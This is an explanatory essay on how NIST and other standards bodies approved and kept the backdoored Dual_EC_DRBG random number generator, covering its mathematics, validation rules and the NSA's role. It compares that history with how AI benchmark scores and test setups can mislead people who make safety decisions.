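# How flawed technical standards get approved and stay in use, from Dual_EC_DRBG to AI benchmarks

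## What do standards bodies, validation schemes and AI benchmarks do?

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. It came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as one of four generators in SP 800-90. Cryptographers soon showed that it could contain a back door, a hidden property that lets someone with secret knowledge defeat a system's security. Dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it, and RSA Security made it the default in its BSAFE library, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen recount in *Dual EC* (2015). NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents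 that Edward Snowden had leaked.

Companies and governments now judge AI systems with tests called benchmarks. Many people who rely on a benchmark score can't easily check the benchmark themselves, so they trust whoever published or endorsed it. A programmer choosing a random number generator in 2006 was in much the same position. How similar the two cases are depends on what the institutions involved do, which is easy to misunderstand.

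### Why cryptography needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. Cryptographers want to publish the scrambling method, so that anyone can look for faults in it, and keep only the key secret. The key must therefore be impossible to guess, as Kostyuk and Landau explain in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022). A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to try. But if an eavesdropper knows that the sender's software could have produced only a million of them, an ordinary laptop can try all million.

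Computers can collect true randomness from physical processes, but too slowly for the number of keys they need. So software collects a small amount, called a seed, and a random number generator stretches it into a long stream of bits. The stretching is deterministic, so anyone who has the seed can compute the whole stream. A good generator must ensure that nobody can work out the rest of the stream from a part of it, because protocols send some of the generator's numbers publicly as nonces, which are used only once, and use others as secret keys.

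Users of a bad random number generator see no sign of trouble, because their messages still encrypt and decrypt and the bits still look random. Programmers could read the published research and pick a generator that has survived scrutiny, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of time and that most programmers rely on standards organisations instead.

### NIST, ANSI and ISO

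NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, founded in 1901 as the national measurement institute. It is not a regulator, and according to *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on StandardsPortal.org, it has no control over the standards work of other federal agencies. It has more influence in cryptography than this suggests. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made it responsible for writing standards for federal computer systems and required it to draw on the NSA for technical advice. National security systems are outside its remit. NIST's standards are also widely used outside the government. Manufacturers built DES, an encryption standard of the 1970s, into equipment for federal agencies, and Kostyuk and Landau describe how industry and some foreign governments also came to use it.

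Dual_EC_DRBG passed through NIST, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ANSI is a non-profit organisation whose membership fee is high enough that few universities join. ISO admits only national standards bodies, of which ANSI is the American one, so individual cryptographers cannot join. Both organisations sell their standards, whereas NIST publishes its own online for free. Academic cryptographers provide much of the criticism of proposals at NIST, but far fewer of them examine proposals that start at ANSI or ISO.

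### One product, four acts

People who call something "a NIST standard" or "FIPS-certified" tend to conflate four acts: writing a specification, recommending it, validating a product against it, and requiring validated products. Different people perform these acts at different times to answer different questions. As an example, a hypothetical small firm called Larkfield writes file-encryption software in 2008 and hopes to sell it to the US Department of Agriculture.

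Larkfield's engineers need a random number generator, so they download the revised edition of SP 800-90, Barker and Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators (Revised)* (2007). This specification describes four generators step by step. Two use hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint; one uses a block cipher, a standard kind of encryption; and the fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses the mathematics of elliptic curves. A specification lets programmers working separately write software that behaves identically, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

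The same document is also a recommendation. Barker and Kelsey, who both worked at NIST, wrote it for federal agencies and left everyone else free to use it or not. They judged that all four generators provided acceptable security at the time of publication. An engineer at Larkfield who trusts NIST's judgment has little reason to rule any of them out. Suppose the engineer picks Dual_EC_DRBG.

To get its cryptographic module validated, Larkfield next pays an independent, accredited laboratory to test it. The module is the part of the software that does the encrypting. Larkfield may not use a laboratory that it owns. To check the generator, the laboratory sends Larkfield a file of inputs, Larkfield runs them through its software, and the laboratory compares the results with those of a reference version that NIST supplies. The laboratory also tests the whole module against FIPS 140-2, the federal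 standard for cryptographic modules in those years. It then reports to NIST and its Canadian partner, the Communications Security Establishment, which have run the validation programme together since 1995. If their reviewers are satisfied, the two agencies issue a numbered certificate. A module without a certificate number doesn't count as validated. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003), in its update of December 2007, rejects even the claim that a module "meets all the requirements of FIPS 140-2" if the vendor can't cite a certificate.

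A separate rule requires federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data to use validated modules, and NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted. In 2002 Congress abolished the power to waive such standards. The Department of Agriculture can therefore buy Larkfield's software for this purpose only because it has a certificate. The Canadian government, which helps issue the certificates, only recommended that its departments buy validated modules. Private firms had no obligation unless they did business with the US government, yet NIST observed that many of them demanded validation anyway. Larkfield's second customer might well be a bank that asks for the certificate because its purchasing staff don't know how to interpret any other evidence of quality.

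### How a recommendation acquired force

Barker and Kelsey's document, which specified Dual_EC_DRBG, was a Special Publication (the "SP" in its name). Some accounts make the understandable mistake of calling Dual_EC_DRBG a Federal Information Processing Standard, or FIPS, as Kostyuk and Landau do repeatedly. The Secretary of Commerce approves each FIPS, as NIST's *Compliance FAQs* explain, and agencies must obey it wherever its terms make it mandatory. Special Publications are guidance that the White House budget office told agencies to follow, though NIST noted that agencies generally had some latitude in how they did so.

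SP 800-90 was guidance, but it got its force from Annex C to FIPS 140-2, a binding standard. Federal users had to run modules in a mode that allowed only approved methods, and NIST listed the approved random number generators in Annex C. The October 2007 edition, Campbell and Easter's *Annex C* (2007), has six entries for deterministic generators. The sixth is SP 800-90, which NIST added on 24 January 2007. The entry covers the whole publication, without distinguishing among its four generators, which included Dual_EC_DRBG. It was still there in Easter and French's *Annex C* (2012), by which time the publication had become SP 800-90A. Nobody had to use Dual_EC_DRBG, but a firm that did could satisfy a rule that federal buyers had no power to waive.

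In their NIST glossary, Barker and Kelsey define "Approved" as "FIPS approved, NIST Recommended and/or validated" by the validation programme. The word therefore covers a binding standard, a piece of advice and the result of a laboratory test. A buyer who reads that a generator is approved can't tell which of these applies, or who looked for flaws and how hard they looked.

### What validation can and cannot catch

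Validation does catch security flaws. NIST surveyed its laboratories about the first 164 modules tested, and they had found security flaws in 80 of them. In addition, 88 of 332 tests of individual algorithms revealed security flaws. NIST runs the programme and had an interest in showing its worth, but these rates are high for products whose makers thought them ready for sale.

The algorithm test checks only whether a product matches its specification, not whether the specification is any good. If Larkfield's engineers copy a flawed generator faithfully, their software will give the same answers as NIST's reference version and pass. Validation also covers only the module, not the product around it. NIST still warns buyers that it offers no assurance that a product uses its validated module correctly.

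A certificate also makes a product harder to change. Under the 2007 rules, a vendor that altered a validated module had to have it revalidated, and larger changes required more retesting. If Larkfield had wanted to replace its generator with a better one in 2009, it would have had to go back to the laboratory. A module that nobody changed kept its validation indefinitely. NIST has since introduced end dates. For example, certificate 5581 in its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an online register that the agency keeps current, covers a module for the programming language Go and runs until November 2031. But validation is still slow. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes the wait for OpenSSL, a widely used free library. Its developers released a version with new algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers in April 2025,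 and the matching certificate arrived about 19 months later. Customers who must use validated cryptography had little choice but to wait.

### What an AI benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. An evaluator gives the model each task, and a program, a person or another AI model marks the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. The evaluator also has to decide how to word the instructions, which tools the model may use, and how much time or how many attempts it gets. This test setup can matter as much as the tasks.

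In a hypothetical example, a benchmark consists of 200 computer programs, each with one known bug, and a model passes a task if its repaired program passes a set of hidden checks. An AI company runs its new model once on each program, with no tools. The model repairs 104 of them and scores 52%. Under the company's safety policy, any model that scores 60% or more needs extra safeguards before release, because skill with bugs is also useful to attackers. The company therefore releases the model without the extra safeguards.

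Now a second team runs the same model on the same 200 programs, but lets it execute code and gives it three attempts per program, counting a task as passed if any attempt succeeds. The model repairs 136 programs and scores 68%. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap. With 200 tasks, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about seven points either way, so 52% is clearly below the company's threshold and 68% is clearly above it. The difference comes from the test setup, and a policy that gives only "60% on the benchmark" as its threshold doesn't specify which setup to use.

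The benchmark itself may also be wrong. Suppose the hidden checks for 20 of the programs contain mistakes and rejected 20 correct repairs in the first run. The true result was then 124 out of 200, or 62%, and the company should have added the safeguards. Its staff could have followed their policy exactly and still made the wrong decision, much as Larkfield could pass every test with a bad generator.

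The company can also give the 52% score to a regulator that asks for evidence that its model is safe. The official who reads it sees a percentage and the name of a benchmark. To learn about the faulty checks, the official would have to obtain and review the 200 programs, and an official with the time and skill to do that would have less need of a benchmark. NIST, which now also works on AI testing, makes a related point in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 call for comments on voluntary draft guidance. It grants that benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, but says they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which is much the same reason programmers turned to standards bodies for random number generators.

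The likeness is limited because a flawed benchmark does harm less directly than a flawed random number generator. The generator is a working part of the product, so a flaw in it makes the product insecure. A benchmark only measures an AI system. A bad one doesn't change how safe the system is, and the harm comes from the decisions people base on the score.

### Endorsement, defaults and reluctance to withdraw

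An endorsement is any act by which a body with authority marks a method as acceptable. Several endorsements helped keep Dual_EC_DRBG in use for so long: NIST's recommendation in SP 800-90, the entry in Annex C, and a certificate for each validated product that contained it. Endorsements accumulate easily because each body can rely on the work of the one before. A benchmark can be endorsed in the same way, when a company writes it into a safety policy or a government agency names it in guidance.

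Defaults matter at a later stage. A default is the option that a product uses unless someone changes it, and hardly anyone changes a random number generator. Larkfield's customers would not know that their software had a random number generator. AI evaluators have defaults too. A team that wants to compare its model with last year's will use the tests, and often the test setup, that everybody used last year.

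Organizations are also reluctant to withdraw a method once it is in use. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG on its approved list for six years after two Microsoft researchers announced a possible back door in August 2007, although withdrawing it should in principle have been easy. Barker and Kelsey had explained that two computers can use different generators and still communicate, so any vendor could switch without waiting for the others. They had also justified approving several kinds of generator at once by saying that users could move promptly to another kind if someone found a new attack on one. An AI benchmark is in one respect harder to give up, because scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one.

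## What was wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG?

Dual_EC_DRBG was slow, its output was slightly biased, and whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Only this last flaw, the back door, would have let someone read encrypted traffic. Both the bias and the back door came from the generator releasing too many bits at each step.

### How the generator works

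Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number, called its state, which starts out as the random seed. It updates the state and produces output by arithmetic on an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. Adding two points on the curve by a fixed rule gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. Shortcuts make this fast even for numbers with 77 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find the number from the starting point and the result. That task is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and much of modern encryption relies on its being hard.

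Barker and Kelsey's specification gives two fixed points, P and Q. At each step the generator multiplies P by the current state, and the x-coordinate of the result becomes the new state. It then multiplies Q by the new state, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240. (Two larger curves work the same way.) An eavesdropper can't recover the state from the output, because that would mean reversing the multiplication by Q.

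However, P is always Q multiplied by some whole number. If the designer picked Q at random, finding this number means solving the discrete logarithm problem. But a designer can also choose the number first and calculate one point from the other. They could then use it to get from a piece of visible output to the next hidden state, and so predict the generator's output until it takes in fresh randomness.

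Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), compared the secret linking number to a skeleton key. Eavesdroppers could easily find output to use it on, because nonces are sent unencrypted. Schneier warned that anyone with the number would need to monitor only one connection over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, to break its security.

### Slowness without a proof

Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three generators in SP 800-90. It multiplies points on an elliptic curve, which takes a computer far longer than the quick operations the others use. Schneier put it at a thousand times slower than the alternatives. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) put it at about a hundred times slower, even with every known optimisation.

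Cryptographers sometimes accept a slow generator because it comes with a security proof, which shows that anyone who could break the generator could also solve a well-known hard problem. In *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) thought that such a proof might be the only argument for choosing Dual_EC_DRBG, but Barker and Kelsey had offered only an informal discussion instead of one.

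In 2007, Brown and Gjøsteen's *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* proved the design secure if three mathematical problems are hard and Q is random. It also showed that one of the three problems is not hard when the generator drops only 16 bits, as the standard version does. The proof therefore does not cover the standard version, whose users accepted the drawbacks of a provably secure generator without the proven security.

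### The bias

In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that an observer could predict the generator's next bit slightly better than chance, with an advantage of 0.0011. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko independently reached a similar result that May.

Their explanation starts from the 16 missing bits. These can be filled in 65,536 ways, so each output has 65,536 possible x-coordinates. About half of these don't belong to any point on the curve, and each of the rest belongs to two points. An output therefore corresponds to about 65,536 points on average, but the number typically varies by about 256 either way. The generator lands on all points about equally often, so outputs that correspond to more points turn up more often.

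Schoenmakers and Sidorenko generated 1.32 million blocks of output and found an average count of 65,537 points, compared with 65,536 for truly random bits. A test based on this difference can tell the generator from a truly random source 50.08% of the time using one block. With 4,000 blocks, it succeeds about 55% of the time and takes two and a half hours on an ordinary computer.

Schoenmakers and Sidorenko said this flaw made the generator insecure, since cryptographers require that nobody can tell a generator's output from random bits. Gjøsteen conceded that the practical impact was modest but thought the flaw unacceptable in a design of this kind. Brown and Gjøsteen later argued that the bias is harmless when the output serves as keys or nonces, but not when it directly masks a message. They seem right about keys, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that some keys are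 slightly more common than others.

The bias is more troubling for what it suggests about the design process. In *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), Green found it baffling that specialists at NIST and the NSA had allowed it, since researchers had already studied the problem in similar generators. Dual_EC_DRBG released nearly 94% of each x-coordinate, while earlier designs released between half and two-thirds.

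### One change would have dealt with both

Schoenmakers and Sidorenko observed that their attack would become impractical if the generator released, say, 176 bits per step instead of 240. It would then drop 80 bits per step instead of 16. By Brown and Gjøsteen's formula, the bias halves with every two extra bits dropped, so it would fall from about one part in 641 to about one part in 2.8 trillion.

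Dropping more bits from each output also obstructs the back door. Someone who knows the secret number must still find the point behind an output by guessing the missing bits. With 16 bits missing, a desktop computer can try every possibility. With 80 missing, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need some 38 million years. Dropping 128 bits, half the total, would put the search beyond any conceivable computer. It would also have made a slow generator almost twice as slow, since each step would yield only 128 bits for the same work.

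In May 2006, before anyone had publicly announced the back door, NIST could have closed it just by fixing the bias. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko warned that releasing fewer bits wouldn't supply the missing security proof. Later that year, *Efficient Pseudorandom Generators Based on the DDH Assumption* (Farashahi, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, 2006) presented a modified version that had such a proof, but NIST had already issued SP 800-90 without repairing the generator.

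### Why nobody could prove who held the secret

Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson made the possible back door public in August 2007, in a short talk at Crypto, a cryptography conference in California. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they replaced Q with a point they had made from their own secret number. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's hidden state.

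Others had come close to the same point. In 2006, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko wrote down the relation between P and Q and noted that the number linking them would be difficult to determine. That is true for everyone except a person who chose the number before choosing the points. A few members of the standards committees had seen the danger even earlier but had not drawn public attention to it.

Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and they did not know whether the designer was aware of the problem. The experiment proved that a designer could hold a secret number for the real Q, but not that one did. To calculate that number, an outsider would have had to solve the problem that makes the generator secure against everyone who doesn't have it. Solving it would have broken the generator without showing whether the designer had ever known the number.

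A designer who had picked Q innocently and kept no secret number could not prove it afterwards either, because nobody can demonstrate that they don't know a number.

Cryptographers had a standard way to rule this out. A designer takes a published string of text, feeds it to a hash function, and uses the result to set Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same point. Since nobody can find a string that hashes to a chosen result, the designer can't have started from a secret number. Trying thousands of strings wouldn't help either, because the designer wouldn't know the linking number for any of the resulting points.

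In a December 2013 presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey said the "obvious choice" was to generate both points verifiably and put them in the standard. The committee instead let implementers generate their own points, but Kelsey knew of nobody who had. Shumow and Ferguson had suggested using a new random Q for every copy of the generator, which would at least have prevented one key from working on every copy.

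### Would the back door work in real software?

Predicting a generator's output in a laboratory is easier than breaking a real connection, where an eavesdropper may see too few random bits or see them in an awkward order. Checkoway and colleagues therefore tested four software libraries that used the generator for TLS: two versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and a validated edition of OpenSSL. They didn't have the secret number for the official constants, so they substituted constants of their own, and then tried to recover the keys that the software used. (Intruders did something similar to Juniper Networks' firewalls.)

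The weakness could be exploited in practice wherever the generator worked. On a small research cluster, recovering the generator's hidden state took at most about three seconds for the C version of BSAFE and about an hour for the Java version. For Microsoft's library, it took one to three hours, depending on how much traffic the eavesdropper had seen.

OpenSSL had passed validation, but a bug stopped the library from working whenever a user switched on Dual_EC_DRBG. After the researchers fixed the bug, the attack took anywhere from about a second to well over an hour, and could take much longer, because OpenSSL mixed in extra data that an attacker would have to guess. Quite possibly nobody used the generator in OpenSSL, since anyone who did must have fixed the bug without reporting it.

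These results establish what a holder of the secret number could have done. Checkoway and colleagues deliberately left aside whether such a person existed.

### Did the NSA plant it?

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. The agency had privately described its campaign to get the standard accepted internationally as "a challenge in finesse". A later Times article named Dual_EC_DRBG. According to the summary of that article in the Benton Institute's *Government Announces Steps to Restore Confidence on Encryption Standards*, the memos suggested that the NSA had generated the algorithm and that it contained a back door for the agency.

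This is the most direct evidence, but the newspaper did not release the memos, and its reporters worded their claims cautiously. Other facts support their reading. Kelsey confirmed that P and Q came from the generator's designers at the NSA. Checkoway and colleagues quote leaked documents about a $250-million-a-year programme to make commercial systems easier to spy on, partly by influencing standards. According to Scientific American, NIST responded that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". That may well be true, but it doesn't clear the NSA, because NIST did not choose P and Q.

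Two later episodes look suspicious. In March 2007 NIST added an extra update of the state after each request for random numbers, officially to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the change also made the back door usable in cases where the 2006 version had blocked it, and that a simpler change would have protected earlier output better. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal, at the Defense Department's request, for TLS to send longer random numbers in public. Bernstein and colleagues could find no good security reason for it, and it would have reduced the computation needed to use the back door. Neither episode proves much on its own. None of Checkoway and colleagues' attacks depended on the 2007 change, and the TLS proposal expired without becoming a standard.

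Former NSA officials have given a more innocent account. Richard George, who was technical director of the agency's defensive arm until 2011, said in May 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow. Schneier had also thought in 2007 that the generator made little sense as a back door, because it was too slow to attract users and the flaw was rather obvious. But it did get users, as the default generator in BSAFE. The NSA's own use is consistent with either account, because a back door that only the NSA could open would pose little danger to the agency.

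George also said that no critic had generated new constants and shown that the attack worked in practice, although Checkoway and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before.

Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in February 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as researchers found the potential for a trapdoor, and he called its failure to do so regrettable. A group of cryptographers replied in a 2015 letter to the Notices of the American Mathematical Society that Wertheimer had never directly denied that there was a back door. Their complaint is fair, but the missing denial is weak evidence of a back door because the agency keeps most of its work secret.

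Nobody has published the secret number. If someone did, anyone could quickly confirm it by multiplying Q by it and checking that the answer was P. The fact that it hasn't been published is little evidence either way, because an agency that held the number would want to keep it secret. The NSA also hasn't published a string of text from which others could regenerate Q, which would have cleared the agency if it had generated Q that way. In December 2024, Green and Justin Schuh were still debating whether the NSA had planted a back door or merely blundered, in the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (2024). A deliberate back door is much more likely, given the reported memos and the NSA's control of the constants. But the evidence is still circumstantial, and the public did not yet know about the memos in 2007, when NIST had to decide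 what to do.

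## How was Dual_EC_DRBG approved despite objections?

NIST's editors knew about the bias and the possible back door before they published SP 800-90 in June 2006. They kept Dual_EC_DRBG because the NSA wanted it and they trusted the NSA. Much of the evidence for this comes from NIST, whose staff explained the decision to a panel of outside experts in May 2014. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes the minutes and the experts' seven individual reports.

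### A banking standard becomes a government project

Dual_EC_DRBG first appeared in a draft of X9.82, a standard for random number generation. X9, the ANSI-accredited committee for the financial industry, had started the project in 1998 and made little progress for five years. Work picked up around 2003, when Kelsey joined and the committee added Dual_EC_DRBG to the draft. By Kelsey's account, the project eventually became mainly an American government effort. Employees of NIST and the NSA did most of the work, with some help from Canada's Communications Security Establishment.

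According to Kelsey's *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, the NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG and a hash-based generator that NIST then modified extensively. NIST supplied the other two generators. NIST's staff concentrated on the kinds of cryptography they knew, and none of them was an expert in elliptic curves.

In an internal draft of X9.82, probably from 2004, Kelsey was trying to write advice on when to choose Dual_EC_DRBG. He stopped at "Okay, so here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from several people, including "one of the NSA guys". Later in the draft he suggested that a very conservative designer might pick the generator, but added, "I'm really blowing smoke here". Bernstein and colleagues, who quote these notes, take them as a sign that Kelsey relied critically on the NSA's advice. That seems right, and it means NIST was asking the generator's designers to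 help tell readers when to use it.

Kostyuk and Landau argue that the NSA avoided academic scrutiny by taking the generator to ANSI and ISO before NIST. The dates only partly support this, since X9.82 was already five years old when the committee added Dual_EC_DRBG. But scrutiny was lacking, whatever the NSA intended. X9 did not make its documents public, which was one reason NIST started SP 800-90 in 2005. NIST then used essentially the same text. Steve Lipner, a Microsoft security executive on the 2014 panel, concluded that NIST had apparently adopted parts of it without complete review.

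### How American text replaced ISO's draft

By the summer of 2003 ISO was well into drafting its own standard for random number generators, and the draft did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. It drew more than 150 comments, most of them minor corrections, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. In a comment that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, it said the draft lacked depth and was not developed enough to be a standard. It proposed that ISO work instead from an attached 153-page American draft, an early version of X9.82, which described Dual_EC_DRBG in full, with the same P and Q that NIST later published.

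The American argument was weak because X9.82 was itself unapproved and needed more work, as the Americans conceded in the same comment. ISO nevertheless adopted the American text, including Dual_EC_DRBG, and published its standard in 2005. NIST followed in June 2006. X9, the American committee responsible for X9.82, did not approve the final version until 2007.

Bernstein and colleagues presume that this episode is what the NSA privately called "a challenge in finesse". That is plausible, but the comment came from the US national body, so it is hard to tell how large a part the NSA played in it. One small clue is a slide from a 2004 NIST workshop that mentions the submission to ISO and refers readers to Debby Wallner, an NSA employee. The source for this is Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014), a page on the website that Bernstein and colleagues run.

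### The emails about Q

NIST held that workshop in July 2004. ANSI gave NIST special permission to post the current draft of X9.82 beforehand, and NIST took it down afterwards. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented Dual_EC_DRBG. In his slides, Johnson justified the generator's slowness by promising "increased assurance". None of the workshop documents named its designer.

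On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that P was the curve's usual starting point and Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". A private key is a secret number, and the public key is the starting point multiplied by it, so whoever made Q this way would have known the number that opens the back door.

Johnson added that Q could instead have come from a public procedure, like other standard points, but he wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey forwarded the reply to a colleague within half an hour. NIST had the essential facts in writing almost three years before Shumow and Ferguson's talk, but Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why they mattered.

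Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the 2014 panel, summarised the exchange as NIST asking who had generated the constants and being told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. Johnson's email is more specific and more damaging to the NSA. He explained, at least privately, what kind of number Q was, but said he had been forbidden to discuss the safer way of generating it. An agency that had already built equipment around its constants might want to keep them, but that would not justify stopping someone from mentioning an alternative. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine any legitimate reason for the ban. The only evidence for it is a single line from Johnson, and nobody has published the NSA's instruction.

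### Who knew about the back door before publication

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, two participants in the X9 discussions, worked out the back door within three months of these emails. Both worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that held patents on elliptic curve cryptography and licensed some of them to the NSA. On 21 January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional US patent application naming them as the inventors. According to Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*, the application described how someone who knew the number linking P and Q could predict the generator's output. It covered using this property to give law enforcement access to encrypted messages, as well as ways to prevent such access, including the public procedure that Johnson was not allowed to discuss.

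The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend keeping them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in the spring of 2005, and an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy on 2 February 2006. Project Bullrun concludes that the NSA knew of the back door by 2005. The records support a slightly weaker claim, that the department, which includes the NSA, had the application in 2005 and that someone at the NSA had reviewed it by February 2006. No record shows whether the reviewer told the people working on SP 800-90. The reviewer could have recommended against secrecy because the agency had nothing to hide, or because it did not want to draw attention to the application.

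Certicom's patent application became public on 27 July 2006, a month after SP 800-90, but few people noticed it until December 2013. Brown later said he had tried to make the possibility of a backdoor known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper, and had expected later publicity to make NIST withdraw the constants. The patent application was a poor way to warn people, and Certicom also had a commercial interest because it was seeking to patent the remedy.

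According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned the X9 committee about the problem in 2005, two years before he and Shumow announced it publicly. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to be eligible for FIPS validation, and considered it reasonable to let other users generate their own. The committee did not consider the back door a real threat. NIST told the 2014 panel that it had thought a back door unlikely and that the Department of Defense was already using the generator as specified. At least one commercial vendor had also built a product with the original P and Q.

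### The compromise over P and Q

X9 and NIST responded by adding an appendix that explained how to generate new points verifiably, but they kept the NSA's points as the recommended ones. Barker and Kelsey's text even told readers to use them "to avoid using potentially weak points", as Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) points out. Discouraging other points made some sense, because a vendor that chose its own could plant a back door. But the appendix already addressed that risk by requiring proof that any new points were random, and nobody had asked the NSA for the same proof about the original ones.

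Another rule in SP 800-90 made the new option of generating different points nearly worthless. Products that needed FIPS 140-2 validation had to use the listed curves "with associated points", meaning the NSA's P and Q. Suppose that the engineers at Larkfield, the hypothetical firm that sells encryption software to the Department of Agriculture, had distrusted these points. They could have followed the appendix and built a version of Dual_EC_DRBG for which nobody held the secret. But the laboratory's test used only the original points, so Larkfield's software would have failed even though it worked correctly. The department couldn't have bought uncertified software for sensitive data.

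Larkfield could still have obtained a certificate by switching to one of the other three generators. That would have been the sensible choice, but SP 800-90 gave Larkfield's engineers no reason to distrust the constants P and Q. It didn't mention that they came from the NSA or explain what the person who chose them might be able to do.

The validation rule was already in the June 2004 draft of X9.82, before the compromise, and nobody changed it when the committee added the section on alternative points. This may have been an oversight. The rule itself could have been written for administrative convenience, because a laboratory that checks a generator by comparing outputs needs everyone to use the same constants. Under the rule, only the NSA's constants qualified for federal sales.

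The need to protect existing equipment did not justify approving the generator with the NSA's Q. Preneel called the argument very weak, since machines with different generators can still communicate. NIST could have recommended a new, publicly generated Q and still validated older devices that used the NSA's. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, suggested that NIST could easily have held a public ceremony to choose new constants. NIST could also have dropped the generator and kept the other three in the standard.

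### Six and a half weeks for comments

NIST published its draft of SP 800-90 on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. Outsiders had six and a half weeks, including Christmas, to examine four generators. Gjøsteen's paper on the bias reached NIST in March, after the deadline, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko's stronger result appeared in May.

The deadline does not explain why NIST left the bias in place, because NIST acted on other late comments. Bernstein and colleagues show this using documents that the journalist Jeff Larson obtained in 2014. Matt Campagna of Pitney Bowes sent one set of these comments on 3 February, and Johnson sent another on 31 March, the same month as Gjøsteen's paper. NIST was still editing the draft in May. When it posted its compilation of public comments online in April 2014, it left out both bias papers and the late comments it had acted on.

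Felten gives a better explanation. The NSA urged NIST to keep the generator and said the bias didn't need to be fixed, and NIST accepted this. Felten suggests that the NSA may have opposed the fix because it would also have closed the back door. The objection was serious by NIST's own standards, because the bias violated the agency's requirements for random number generators, as Kelsey acknowledges.

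NIST published SP 800-90 in June 2006 without correcting the bias. The document listed only Barker and Kelsey as authors and named its co-authors from the NSA in the acknowledgements. Kelsey later admitted that this made it difficult for readers to tell whether the agency had been involved.

### What NIST told the panel in 2014

NIST gave the panel four reasons for its mistake, which Kelsey also sets out:

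- NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked.
- The editing committee was insular and ignored or minimised criticism from outside.
- Dual_EC_DRBG had a champion on the committee, and there was a wish for existing products to comply with the standard.
- NIST kept poor records and managed the project informally.

The first reason explains the most. NIST's staff could understand the warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG, but they had no expert of their own to challenge the NSA's assurances. They were also short of time, which Felten notes they spent on the parts of the standard closer to their expertise. The champion mattered because members of a body like X9 try to compromise, Felten writes, and often accept a proposal that one strong-willed colleague supports if it "seems harmless". NIST was supposed to judge X9's text for itself, but it accepted too much of it without scrutiny.

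Poor records probably did less to cause the mistake, although untracked concerns are easy to drop. They matter more now because they make NIST's account hard to check. Lipner found no clear record of how the editors considered objections and reached decisions. The panel did not see the underlying correspondence either. The NSA was still reviewing its communications with NIST before their release, and it sent nobody to the May meeting.

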